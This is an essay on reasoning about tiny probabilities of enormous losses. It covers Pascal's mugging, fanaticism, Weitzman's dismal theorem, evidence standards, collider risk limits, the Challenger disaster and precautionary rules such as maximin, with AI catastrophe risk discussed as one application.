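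The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the probability that he has the powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10^18, so the expected return is

10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

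Pascal's mistake may be to give every promise the same probability, however large the promise. When the mugger offered money, Pascal believed him less as the offer rose. If the probability kept falling at least in proportion to the offer, the expected return would never grow. But Pascal would need a reason for it to fall that fast, and he cannot get one from experience with ordinary muggers.

Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with a reduction in the risk of human extinction. The Earth may remain habitable for about a billion years. If a billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 100 years, ten quadrillion people could still be born. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion would then save ten lives on average. These assumptions are far more plausible than the mugger's powers, so the argument is harder to dismiss.

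Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he argues, people who maximise expected utility will in some situations very probably end up poor and close to death needlessly. One of his examples is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss lands heads, and doubles with each further toss. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite. By that measure, the player should pay any price to play, although half of all games pay only $2.

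In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day. But what such a threshold excludes depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose a dam could fail in 1,000 different ways, each with an independent chance of one in 20,000. Someone who applies Buffon's threshold to each way will ignore them all, although the dam has about a 5 per cent chance of failing. Barrington raises this problem in *Deontological decision theory* (2022) and adds that people who exclude improbable events no longer care whether a small risk becomes much smaller, or whether the outcome becomes much worse.

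More careful versions have other problems. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either brings back verdicts like the one in the mugging or makes preferences circular. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with what they had at the start. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any theory must be reckless, be timid or allow circular preferences. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one, while a timid theory at some point advises against taking a tiny extra risk for any increase in the prize, however large.

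*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts the reckless option. Wilkinson defines *fanaticism* as the view that any chance of a prize, however tiny, is better than any certain benefit if the prize is large enough. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research that will almost certainly fail but might allow infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. His own intuition favours preventing the malaria death.

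One of his arguments uses a series of attractive trades. Most people would exchange a certainty of saving one life for a 99 per cent chance of saving ten, and would make a similar trade again. If each trade cuts the probability by 1 per cent and multiplies the number of lives by ten, 2,300 trades leave a chance of about one in ten billion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either refuse one of the trades or deny that the last option is better than the first whenever each option is better than the one before it.

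A second argument concerns theories in which extra lives count for less and less once the world contains enough value. Under such a theory, the right choice today could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson also distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in 100 as when the rate was one in a million.

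We don't need to settle this dispute to decide about most of the dangers in this report. Estimates of catastrophe from AI run from 0.2 to 69 per cent, and the dam's owner should drain the reservoir once the risk reaches one in 500. Even Buffon would have taken these probabilities seriously. The dispute matters more for colliders, and for a donor who asks how much one gift changes the chance of extinction, because that change may be tiny even when the chance itself is not.

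### A loss with no upper limit

Enormous numbers can also come from a technical assumption about the shape of a probability curve. The economist Martin Weitzman gave an example, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

Weitzman asked how much people should give up today to protect consumption in a warmer future. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. In a common formula, its value is proportional to

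1 / C^η

where C is consumption and η measures how quickly the value rises as people become poorer. If η is 2, people who consume a tenth as much as today value an extra dollar 100 times as highly. As consumption approaches zero, the value rises without limit.

If scientists knew the average and spread of a bell curve for future warming, extreme warming would have almost no probability. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, which contain no cases of extreme warming. Allowing for this uncertainty gives the curve a *fat tail*, where the probability falls only as fast as some power of the temperature. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it.

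In Weitzman's model, the value of an extra dollar rises exponentially with temperature, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. Suppose each additional degree of warming doubles the loss, and the probability of warming near a given temperature falls with the fourth power of that temperature. Warming of 20 degrees is then one-sixteenth as likely as warming of 10 degrees, but the loss is 1,024 times as large, so 20 degrees contributes 64 times as much to the expected loss. Warming of 30 degrees contributes about 200 times as much as 20. The expected loss grows without limit as higher temperatures are included, so by this calculation society should give up almost everything to protect the future.

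Imposing a maximum loss makes the expected loss finite. But in this example, the expected loss is more than 200 times as large if the loss stops growing at 30 degrees instead of 20. Nobody has data on a society at either temperature, so the answer depends mostly on where the analyst puts the cap. Weitzman wanted economists to admit that their results depended on how they handled extremes, but he did not want society to spend everything on the climate.

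The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of probability curve matters, but argued that the theorem holds only if the curve has a sufficiently fat tail and the formula makes the value of consumption rise without limit as people approach destitution. He found the second condition implausible, because it would justify unlimited spending to reduce even a tiny chance of ruin, and people do not treat small risks that way. In his own climate model, a catastrophe required the climate to be very sensitive to carbon dioxide, damage to rise steeply with temperature, and governments to fail to respond.

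Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity, but the result still depends heavily on the cap. An analyst who picks a thin tail or a low maximum loss has also made an assumption that no data support, and it may matter more than everything else in the model. Showing the results for several caps would at least let readers see this. The theorem also doesn't help anyone decide which danger to deal with first. If two policies each leave a fat-tailed chance of ruin, both expected losses are infinite and the calculation can't rank them.

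### Claims that forbid nothing

Data also cannot constrain a claim that fits whatever happens. The philosopher Karl Popper thought a scientific theory must forbid some observations. He complained that the psychologist Alfred Adler's theory could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life to save the child. According to the theory, the first man wanted to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Since the theory would have fitted either act, neither supported it.

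A claim can make a definite prediction even if nobody can test it yet. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age ruled out rocks a billion years old, although nobody at the time could date a rock that precisely. Geologists later used radioactivity to do so and proved him wrong. Weinberg's straight line for radiation damage also makes a definite prediction at low doses, even if testing it would take more mice than anyone can afford.

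Claims can become untestable when their defenders keep adding assumptions to protect them. Someone who fears strangelets can answer each piece of reassuring evidence by assuming that strangelets have another convenient property, until no natural event could count as evidence against the danger. Adding an assumption to save a theory is not always dishonest. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers saved Newton's theory by assuming that there was an unseen planet. But they also calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to that position. Their assumption was testable because they could have searched there and found nothing. A claim that is compatible with every possible observation could still be true, but no observation can give anyone a reason to believe it.

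Both sides of the argument about AI make claims that are hard to disprove in time. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. Any number of safe years fits his view, because disaster could still come later. An irrecoverable failure would refute LeCun's view that defences will keep pace with attacks, but too late to help anyone. LeCun's prediction that no company will hold a lasting lead is more useful, because people can check it while there is still time to act.

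*Why They Disagree* compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about AI and human extinction, all from interviews on one podcast. In 82 per cent of the pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other, but the speakers disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. They cannot be proved wrong unless they say what they expect to see, and by when.

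### A quarrel about evidence

In January 2026, members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, argued about whether warnings of imminent, very powerful AI rest on evidence. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, the post that began the exchange, criticises three habits. The first is relying on stories, such as the scenario *AI 2027* or the parables in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, although anyone can write a story with a different ending. The second is building forecasting models on guesses. The post compares these models to forecasts in a city council debate about a new railway, where supporters and opponents each adjust the assumptions until the figures suit them. The third is treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another, such as taking progress on programming tasks as proof of progress in general.

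The author wanted results that survive criticism and replication, but did not insist on peer review before publication. Asked for a standard, the author gave the example of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and had measured how long a task they can complete. The author would accept METR's conclusions as better supported if other researchers improved the method and got similar results, but thought even those results would provide little evidence about other kinds of work. The author supported modest preparations for AI threats as part of general crisis planning, which Finland already does, but thought drastic measures required much stronger evidence.

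The main critic agreed that people who expect very powerful AI soon often overestimate the reliability of their methods, but rejected the conclusion. "Doing nothing and sticking with the status quo is also a decision", the critic wrote, and without good evidence, that decision isn't based on evidence either.

The author answered that donors have a third option, which is to give the money to a cause with proven benefits. The critic replied that better evidence of a benefit does not make the benefit larger. A share that will probably return 1 to 2 per cent is more predictable than one that will probably return 0 to 10 per cent, but the second may well have the higher average return.

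The author's answer works for a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, but it helps a government less, because a government has to decide whether to regulate AI companies no matter how much it spends on malaria.

The author also wrote that anyone who relies on evidence that fails scrutiny is advocating pseudoscience. The critic replied that some evidence falls between rigorous studies and pseudoscience. The author compared this position to creationism, arguing that if weak evidence counts, a creationist can cite the existence of life as weak evidence for a designer and multiply it by an infinite reward. The critic is right that there is a middle category. The fault in the creationist's argument is that biologists who accept evolution also expect to find life, so its existence does little to favour a designer over evolution. A preliminary study, by contrast, can favour one view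 over another, if only slightly.

Tomasik's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* gives an example of what people lose by ignoring preliminary studies. Two new pesticides have each had one such study. The first looks very likely to cause cancer and the second does not. A regulator who waits for proof has to treat them alike, whether he assumes pesticides are dangerous or safe until then.

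Another participant worried that enormous stakes could make people less honest. If reducing the risk of extinction by one in a quintillion is worth 100 lives, someone with a good criticism of a warning may feel obliged to keep quiet. The participant thought people excused poor work because it drew attention to the danger, but did not accuse many of them of lying. A reader who suspects this has another reason to discount persuasive warnings, as Alexander discounts persuasive arguments about ancient history.

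A further comment raised the *optimiser's curse*. Anyone who compares many uncertain estimates and picks the highest will tend to pick one that is too high. The commenter suggested that if one cause is ten times less certain than another, its estimate should count for 100 times less. A standard formula gives roughly this result. The weight an estimate deserves is

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is how much the true benefits of different options vary and e is the typical error. If s is 1, an error of 3 gives a weight of 0.1, and an error of 30 gives about 0.0011, which is 90 times less.

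The formula pulls each estimate towards the average for options of its kind. The factor of 100 assumes that true benefits vary equally in both causes. If they vary 30 times as much in the uncertain cause, its estimate gets a weight of one half, despite the larger error. People who think preventing extinction could be vastly more valuable than ordinary charity believe that the true benefits vary that much. Those who doubt it want evidence of that variation before they look at any particular estimate.

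## How much evidence should be required

The forum post called for stronger evidence for drastic measures than for modest ones. An *evidence standard* is how strong the evidence must be to justify a given action, and many institutions already set it according to how much harm a mistake would do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2024) quotes a comparison by the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart-attack patients because missing a real heart attack can be fatal, so a doctor may keep a patient in hospital over a 5 per cent chance of one. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free because most people think it worse to convict an innocent person, so a jury may acquit a defendant who is 90 per cent likely to be guilty.

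### Should scientists weigh the costs?

The philosopher Richard Rudner applied this reasoning to science in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who certifies that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient needs more confidence than someone who certifies a batch of belt buckles. The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term *inductive risk* for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

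Rudner wondered how high a probability of safety the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before the first bomb test, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms. Compton's figure of three in a million, published six years after Rudner wrote, was a partial answer.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of example. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The probability may be high enough for the monkey and too low for the child. A scientist who only accepts or rejects the batch will make the wrong decision for one of them, and always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report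 the probability and let each user decide how to act on it.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has also accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept such hypotheses either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his account looked nothing like ordinary science, in which physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

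In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) objects, more practically, that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Toxicologists give dioxin to rats and compare their tumours with those of untreated rats, so they must first choose how large a difference to count as real. A stricter standard spares industry some needless regulation by producing fewer false alarms, but it harms public health by missing more real dangers. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

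Researchers also have to decide what they are looking at. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 dioxin study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists have examined its slides of female rat livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven pathologists re-examined the slides at the request of the paper industry and settled their disagreements by majority vote. Their lower count led Maine to relax its dioxin regulation. Pathologists who don't know which rats received dioxin cannot easily favour one result, but the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them.

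Finally, someone has to interpret the counts. Rats on the two higher doses had more tumours, while those on the lowest dose did not differ significantly from the untreated ones. Low doses may be harmless, or the groups may have been too small to show the harm. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in 100, a group of 50 would contain only half an extra case on average. Weinberg's mice presented the same problem. According to Douglas, countries that assumed that some dose is harmless set dioxin limits about 100 times as high as countries that did not, such as the United States.

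Douglas is right that a probability calculated from such a study already reflects choices about which errors to risk. Scientists can still follow much of Jeffrey's advice by showing how their results depend on those choices. The pathologists could have published one count that included the borderline growths and another that left them out. But nobody can report alternatives for every small decision in a long study, and researchers make some of these decisions without noticing. Douglas does not think values can replace evidence, and she stresses that wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it.

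### The threshold for a precaution

Once a decision-maker has a probability, the costs determine whether it is high enough to act on. Suppose that a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction e of the risk. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss falls to (1 − e)pL, but the decision-maker has also spent C. The precaution is worthwhile if

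C + (1 − e)pL < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (eL)

Draining the cracked dam costs $20 million and removes the whole risk of a $10 billion loss, so e is 1 and the threshold is one in 500, as before. For a larger example, take a precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the risk of a $10 trillion loss:

$1 billion / (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 1/5,000

An official who refused to spend the money until disaster was 95 per cent likely would be demanding 4,750 times the necessary probability.

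The threshold rises when precautions cost more or remove less of the risk. If this one cost $10 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe were above one in 500. The threshold would be the same if it cost $1 billion but removed only 5 per cent of the risk. If it cost $10 billion and removed only 5 per cent, the threshold would be one in 50.

Precautions can also do harm. If a precaution has a chance q of causing some other loss K, its expected cost is C + qK, and the threshold becomes

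p > (C + qK) / (eL)

Suppose the $1 billion precaution has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a different disaster that would also cost $10 trillion. This adds $1 billion to the precaution's expected cost and doubles the threshold to one in 2,500.

The formula requires someone to express lives and money in the same units. It also treats a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a sure loss of the same average size. Most people are more cautious, which is why they buy insurance even though insurers profit from it on average. Someone who is equally cautious about disasters should act at a lower probability than the formula gives.

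### How small a risk of destroying the Earth?

Kent tried to work out what risk would be acceptable for a collider. He first supposed that RHIC was certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, perhaps through radiation, and thought it clear that nobody would have authorised the experiment. The main bound from supernovae limits the risk of destroying the Earth over ten years to two in 100 million. With six billion people alive, a risk that high also gives 120 expected deaths. To keep the expected number below one, the risk must be below 1.6 in 10 billion, and Kent thought only a risk far below that could count as negligible.

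The physicist Alvaro de Rujula, who led CERN's panel on the danger, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. To any one person, two in 100 million is a trivial risk, comparable to an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. Kent replied that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one, and that sensible people are, if anything, more averse than that to gambles with very large losses.

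He then compared colliders with nuclear waste. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it fell below one in a million a year. Kent took this as a one in a million chance of killing about five people, or five millionths of a death a year on average. For a disaster that would kill six billion, the same average requires an annual probability of about

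(5 × 10^−6) / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^−15

The supernova bound on RHIC's annual risk, two in a billion, is about two million times as high.

Counting future generations lowers the limit again. Kent supposed that ten billion people would be alive at any time over the next billion years and that each would live for 100 years. Destroying the Earth would then prevent

10^10 × 10^9 / 10^2 = 10^17 lives

That is about ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10^−22 a year. Kent found some support for this step in the waste rules, which protect future people at least as much as people today. But those rules protect people who will exist, and do not settle whether it is bad that some people never exist. Kent conceded that it is hard to say who bears that loss.

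Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, starts from three duties to future people: to treat them fairly, to keep their options open and to let humanity complete its unfinished business. He derives an acceptable risk of extinction from each duty, and all three figures are 10^−20 or less.

### Objections to such strict limits

One objection is that Kent counted the harm an experiment might do and ignored its benefits. He replied that the comparison with 120 deaths already allows for the benefits, because people would refuse to run the collider if it meant 120 deaths, even though they know what it is for. He accepted part of the objection for the stricter limits, because the research might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of this need not be small compared with 10^−15. But a laboratory that relies on this argument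 is claiming that the risk is worth taking, and can no longer call it negligible.

Critics told Kent that his limits were utopian and would stop much more than colliders. He answered that limits of one in a million were already in wide use, and that the critics should first identify a specific activity that a stricter limit would wrongly prevent. He was willing to reconsider the limit if nobody could apply it consistently. He also agreed that people value more than survival, as dangerous hobbies show, but he thought human lives were the measure most people could agree on.

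Some officials and scientists at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent put that natural risk at between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. He was not persuaded by the test, because the fact that nearly everyone now alive will die within 120 years would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent. People may also be able to deflect an asteroid, so the natural risk may be avoidable.

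These replies do not address a weakness in the comparison with nuclear waste. The comparison shows that a lax policy on colliders would be inconsistent with a strict policy on waste, but a government could remove the inconsistency by relaxing the rules on waste. If each life is valued at $10 million, an annual risk of 10^−15 of killing six billion people has an expected cost of about $60 a year, which almost any useful experiment would justify. Counting 10^17 future lives equally raises the expected cost to about $1 billion a year. The case for limits as low as 10^−15 therefore depends largely on future generations, or on an aversion to catastrophe much stronger than the expected loss implies.

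Such limits are also very hard to verify, because the argument for safety might be flawed. Even if the chance of a serious flaw is one in a million, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below one in a billion for the total risk to stay below 10^−15.

Physicists have no special authority to decide how much future lives matter. Kent wanted society to agree on the limits, with input from experts who had no stake in the experiment. *Democratising Risk* similarly asks people who study human extinction to state their moral assumptions openly and to make the field's judgements more democratic.

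### Big bang, low bar

Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, suggested the slogan "big bang, low bar" for the principle behind these calculations. It means that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. In the threshold formula, doubling L halves the minimum probability that justifies a precaution.

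Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and concentrate on the harm AI already does. He saw no reason to choose between the two. He thought the editors could not have had enough expertise to dismiss the possibility of an AI catastrophe with the confidence that such high stakes required, though he did not claim to know that one would happen.

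His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Elastic seals in the booster rockets, called O-rings, failed because of the cold. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned his managers that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. One NASA official said he was appalled, and another asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The managers then overruled their engineers.

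NASA's management told the official inquiry into the *Challenger* disaster that it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Even a modest chance that the seals would fail justified waiting for warmer weather, because a delay would have been a small loss compared with a shuttle and seven lives. The engineers who opposed the launch therefore did not need to prove that the seals would fail. But *Challenger*, like other famous blunders, is weak evidence about how often such warnings are right.

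Price thought society should aim to make AI much safer than a shuttle, perhaps closer to commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. He offered this figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. With eight billion people alive, a one in ten million chance of killing everyone means 800 expected deaths. A plane crash kills at most a few hundred people, so his own principle requires a much lower limit for a danger to everyone.

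### Can the bar fall to nothing?

If tiny probabilities matter, the slogan might forbid almost anything for which someone can imagine a large enough disaster. Price suspected that the NASA officials similarly worried that cautious engineers would never let them launch. He replied that decision-makers have to consider the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

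Those estimates answer the objection for AI if they are roughly right, but they don't establish how much evidence to require for other dangers. Expertise helps exclude inventions like the pencilet, but it helps less when a competent physicist describes a mechanism that is merely very unlikely.

The threshold formula sets a limit in some of these cases. As L grows, the cost C matters less and less, and the threshold falls towards zero. But suppose that the precaution itself has a chance q of causing an equally large disaster. The condition is then

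p > C / (eL) + q / e

and q/e stays the same however large L becomes. If a precaution halves the risk of extinction but has a one in a million chance of causing extinction some other way, nobody should use it against a danger less likely than two in a million. A ban on an experiment might have such a chance if the experiment could lead to a discovery that humanity later needs to survive. For a precaution that carries no comparable danger, the bar can still fall to nothing, and the paradoxes about tiny probabilities return.

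### Different standards for different actions

Taking a danger seriously may only mean studying it, which can be reasonable even when the danger is very unlikely. Jeffrey gives an example from Plato's *Meno*, in which Meno doubts that inquiry can lead to knowledge and Socrates says people should inquire anyway. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort that a failed inquiry wastes, Socrates is right even if the chance of success is only one in 1,000.

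The same formula can compare a study with stronger measures. The figures here are invented and assume a danger that would cause a loss of $10 trillion. The 10 per cent given for the study is the chance that it leads to a cheap repair that removes the danger, since a study removes no risk by itself.

| Action | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the danger | $10 million | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
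| Install safeguards | $1 billion | 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Ban the activity | $500 billion | 90% | 1 in 18 |

These thresholds compare each action with doing nothing. If safeguards are available, a ban should also be compared with them. It would cost $499 billion more than the safeguards and remove another 40 per cent of the risk, which is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is above about one in eight.

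At a probability of one in 1,000, the study and the safeguards are worthwhile, but the ban is not. People who say there is not enough evidence of a danger should therefore say which action they think the evidence fails to justify. A critic may refuse to fund a study because the evidence would not support a ban, and a campaigner may demand a ban when the evidence justifies only a study. Price's slogan supports a ban only when the possible loss is large enough relative to the cost of the ban.

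Human extinction may be so great a loss that even a low probability would justify a ban. If the loss in the table were 100 times as great, a ban would be better than doing nothing when the probability of catastrophe was above one in 1,800. That threshold would still be more than 5,000 times as high as the one for the study.

A slower start is often possible as an option between a study and a ban. Kent thought more theoretical work on RHIC, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on its risk very significantly. This would have delayed the full experiment without cancelling it.

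Requiring little evidence before funding a study can also be expensive, because many imagined dangers will qualify. A thousand studies at $10 million each would cost $10 billion. Funders have to rank the dangers, and a study is more useful when its result could change what people do. Suppose experts' estimates of a danger run from one in 1,000 to one in three. With the costs in the table, all of them should support the safeguards, and their disagreement matters only for the ban. A study that narrowed the range could settle whether to impose the ban, so it might be worth $10 million even if it had no chance of finding a repair.

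## Precautionary rules for choosing without reliable probabilities

The thresholds in the previous section help only people who can judge whether a probability is above or below them. The owner of a dam unlike any other may have no reliable way to do that, and governments often face the same difficulty with new chemicals and technologies. Many governments have adopted a version of the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious threats. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, trace its first explicit appearance in an international text to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Gee notes in *More or less precaution?* that France put it in its constitution in 2005.

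### What Rio and Wingspread require

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. It says that states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. At the Wingspread conference in 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe wrote a more demanding version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints both texts, which differ on almost every point.

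| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Demand | Do not use uncertainty as a reason for delay | Take precautionary measures |
| Limit on cost | Measures must be cost-effective, and states act according to their capabilities | None stated |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity |

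A government can comply with Rio and still do nothing if it has a reason other than scientific uncertainty, such as cost. Wingspread requires it to act even against a small harm.

The *burden of proof*, the duty to supply evidence, matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a substance harms one user in 10,000, and the only study followed 1,000 users. The study had a 90 per cent chance of finding no harm. The substance will probably stay on sale if critics must prove harm before a ban. But if the manufacturer must show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the study is far too small, because by the rule of three, that would take about 30,000 unharmed users.

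Defenders of a reversed burden of proof ask companies to prove safety only up to some threshold, though critics often take them to demand proof of absolute safety, which nobody can give. The argument is therefore about how high the threshold should be. The burden also affects how much anyone finds out, because a company whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise may deliberately avoid studying it. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri therefore proposes sharing the burden. Opponents would have to supply some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and proponents would have to supply information about the activity before getting approval.

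Regulators can also build caution into the assumptions they use while evidence is missing. Toxicologists commonly set an acceptable human dose of a chemical by taking a dose found acceptable in animal experiments and dividing it by 100. They use this factor without claiming that humans are 100 times as sensitive as rats, and they can replace it when they learn more.

### The dying lake

Decision theorists have looked for more exact rules that work without probabilities. One rule, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Another, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's outcome and the best outcome that any option would have achieved in the same circumstances.

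An example from Hansson's *The Limits of Precaution* (1997) shows that precautionary rules can lead to different choices. A lake seems to be dying, and the authorities can add iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, others that the lake will recover anyway, and others that it will die anyway. The treatment will also harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

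| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of treating | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Value of doing nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Regret from treating | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Regret from doing nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

(The encyclopedia's table gives the first value as 5, but the example and the regrets require −5.)

Under maximin, the authorities should do nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Under minimax regret, they should treat the lake, because 5 is less than 7. Hansson defends maximin by arguing that precaution means avoiding the worst case, and that only the treatment can lead to a dead lake and sick animals. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits, here the chance to save the lake.

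Someone with probabilities would treat the lake if the first opinion had more than a 5 in 12 chance (about 42 per cent) of being right, because treatment has a certain cost of 5 and gains 12 if that opinion is right. The two rules do not use that probability, but each is sensitive to something else. Suppose one more scientist thinks that an untreated lake will die and also poison the next lake, for a total loss of 24, and that treatment would prevent this. The worst result of doing nothing is now −24, so maximin favours treatment, however few people share that opinion. Hansson acknowledges that users of maximin have to exclude far-fetched scenarios and that it is hard to find a principled way to decide which ones to exclude.

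Adding an option that nobody takes can change which choice minimises maximum regret. Imagine a second chemical that does 9 units of harm and saves the lake only if the third opinion is right. Its maximum regret is 16, so it is a bad choice. But adding it raises the best possible result under the third opinion from −12 to −9, which increases the regret from using iron acetate under that opinion from 5 to 8. The maximum regret from doing nothing is still 7, so under this rule the authorities should now do nothing.

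### When the worst case should decide

Maximin is plainly too cautious as a general rule. Suppose that one option pays 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option to avoid losing a single unit, even if the second would almost certainly pay 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

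- Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

The one-of-a-kind dam meets all four. No reliable probability exists, and the crack makes a burst realistic. Draining the reservoir limits the loss to $20 million, which matters little compared with the destruction of a town. The owner should therefore drain it.

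The dying lake fails the second condition because doing nothing guarantees only that the result will be no worse than a dead lake, and people care a great deal about doing better than that. Gardiner's restricted rule therefore does not support doing nothing in this case, although unrestricted maximin recommends it.

The first condition needs care, because people can know something useful about a probability without knowing it precisely. If the dam's owner could show that the chance of a burst was between one in a million and one in 1,000, the whole range would be below the threshold of one in 500, and there would be no reason to base the decision on the worst case.

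For a collider, the decision depends almost entirely on whether the threat is realistic. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging a threat's plausibility by criteria such as coherence, precision and the existence of precedents or close analogies. He adds that a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost impossible. The strangelet threat, which physicists described in detail and considered very unlikely, would therefore count as plausible, so this kind of test would not have settled whether to run RHIC.

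Gardiner's example is insurance, which people buy against their own losses. Other defenders of precaution appeal to what people owe to others. Catriona McKinnon compares wasting money on climate precautions that turn out to be unnecessary with taking no precautions and leaving later generations struggling or unable to survive. She argues that justice requires avoiding the second outcome, since we should not impose conditions on later people that we could not accept ourselves. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar emphasise consent. They argue that a person may choose to play Russian roulette, but may not play it with somebody else's head, even if the chance of a shot is one in many millions. This explains why a society might be more cautious with public risks than its members are with private ones. Taken literally, though, a rule against imposing even tiny risks without consent would also forbid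 flying aircraft over houses.

The philosopher Greg Bognar thinks Gardiner's rule is redundant. He proposes treating all outcomes as equally likely when nobody knows their probabilities, then choosing the option with the best expected result. He argues that this gives the same answers wherever Gardiner's conditions hold and also works in other cases. Both rules do give the same answer for the dam, where an even chance of a burst means an expected loss of $5 billion.

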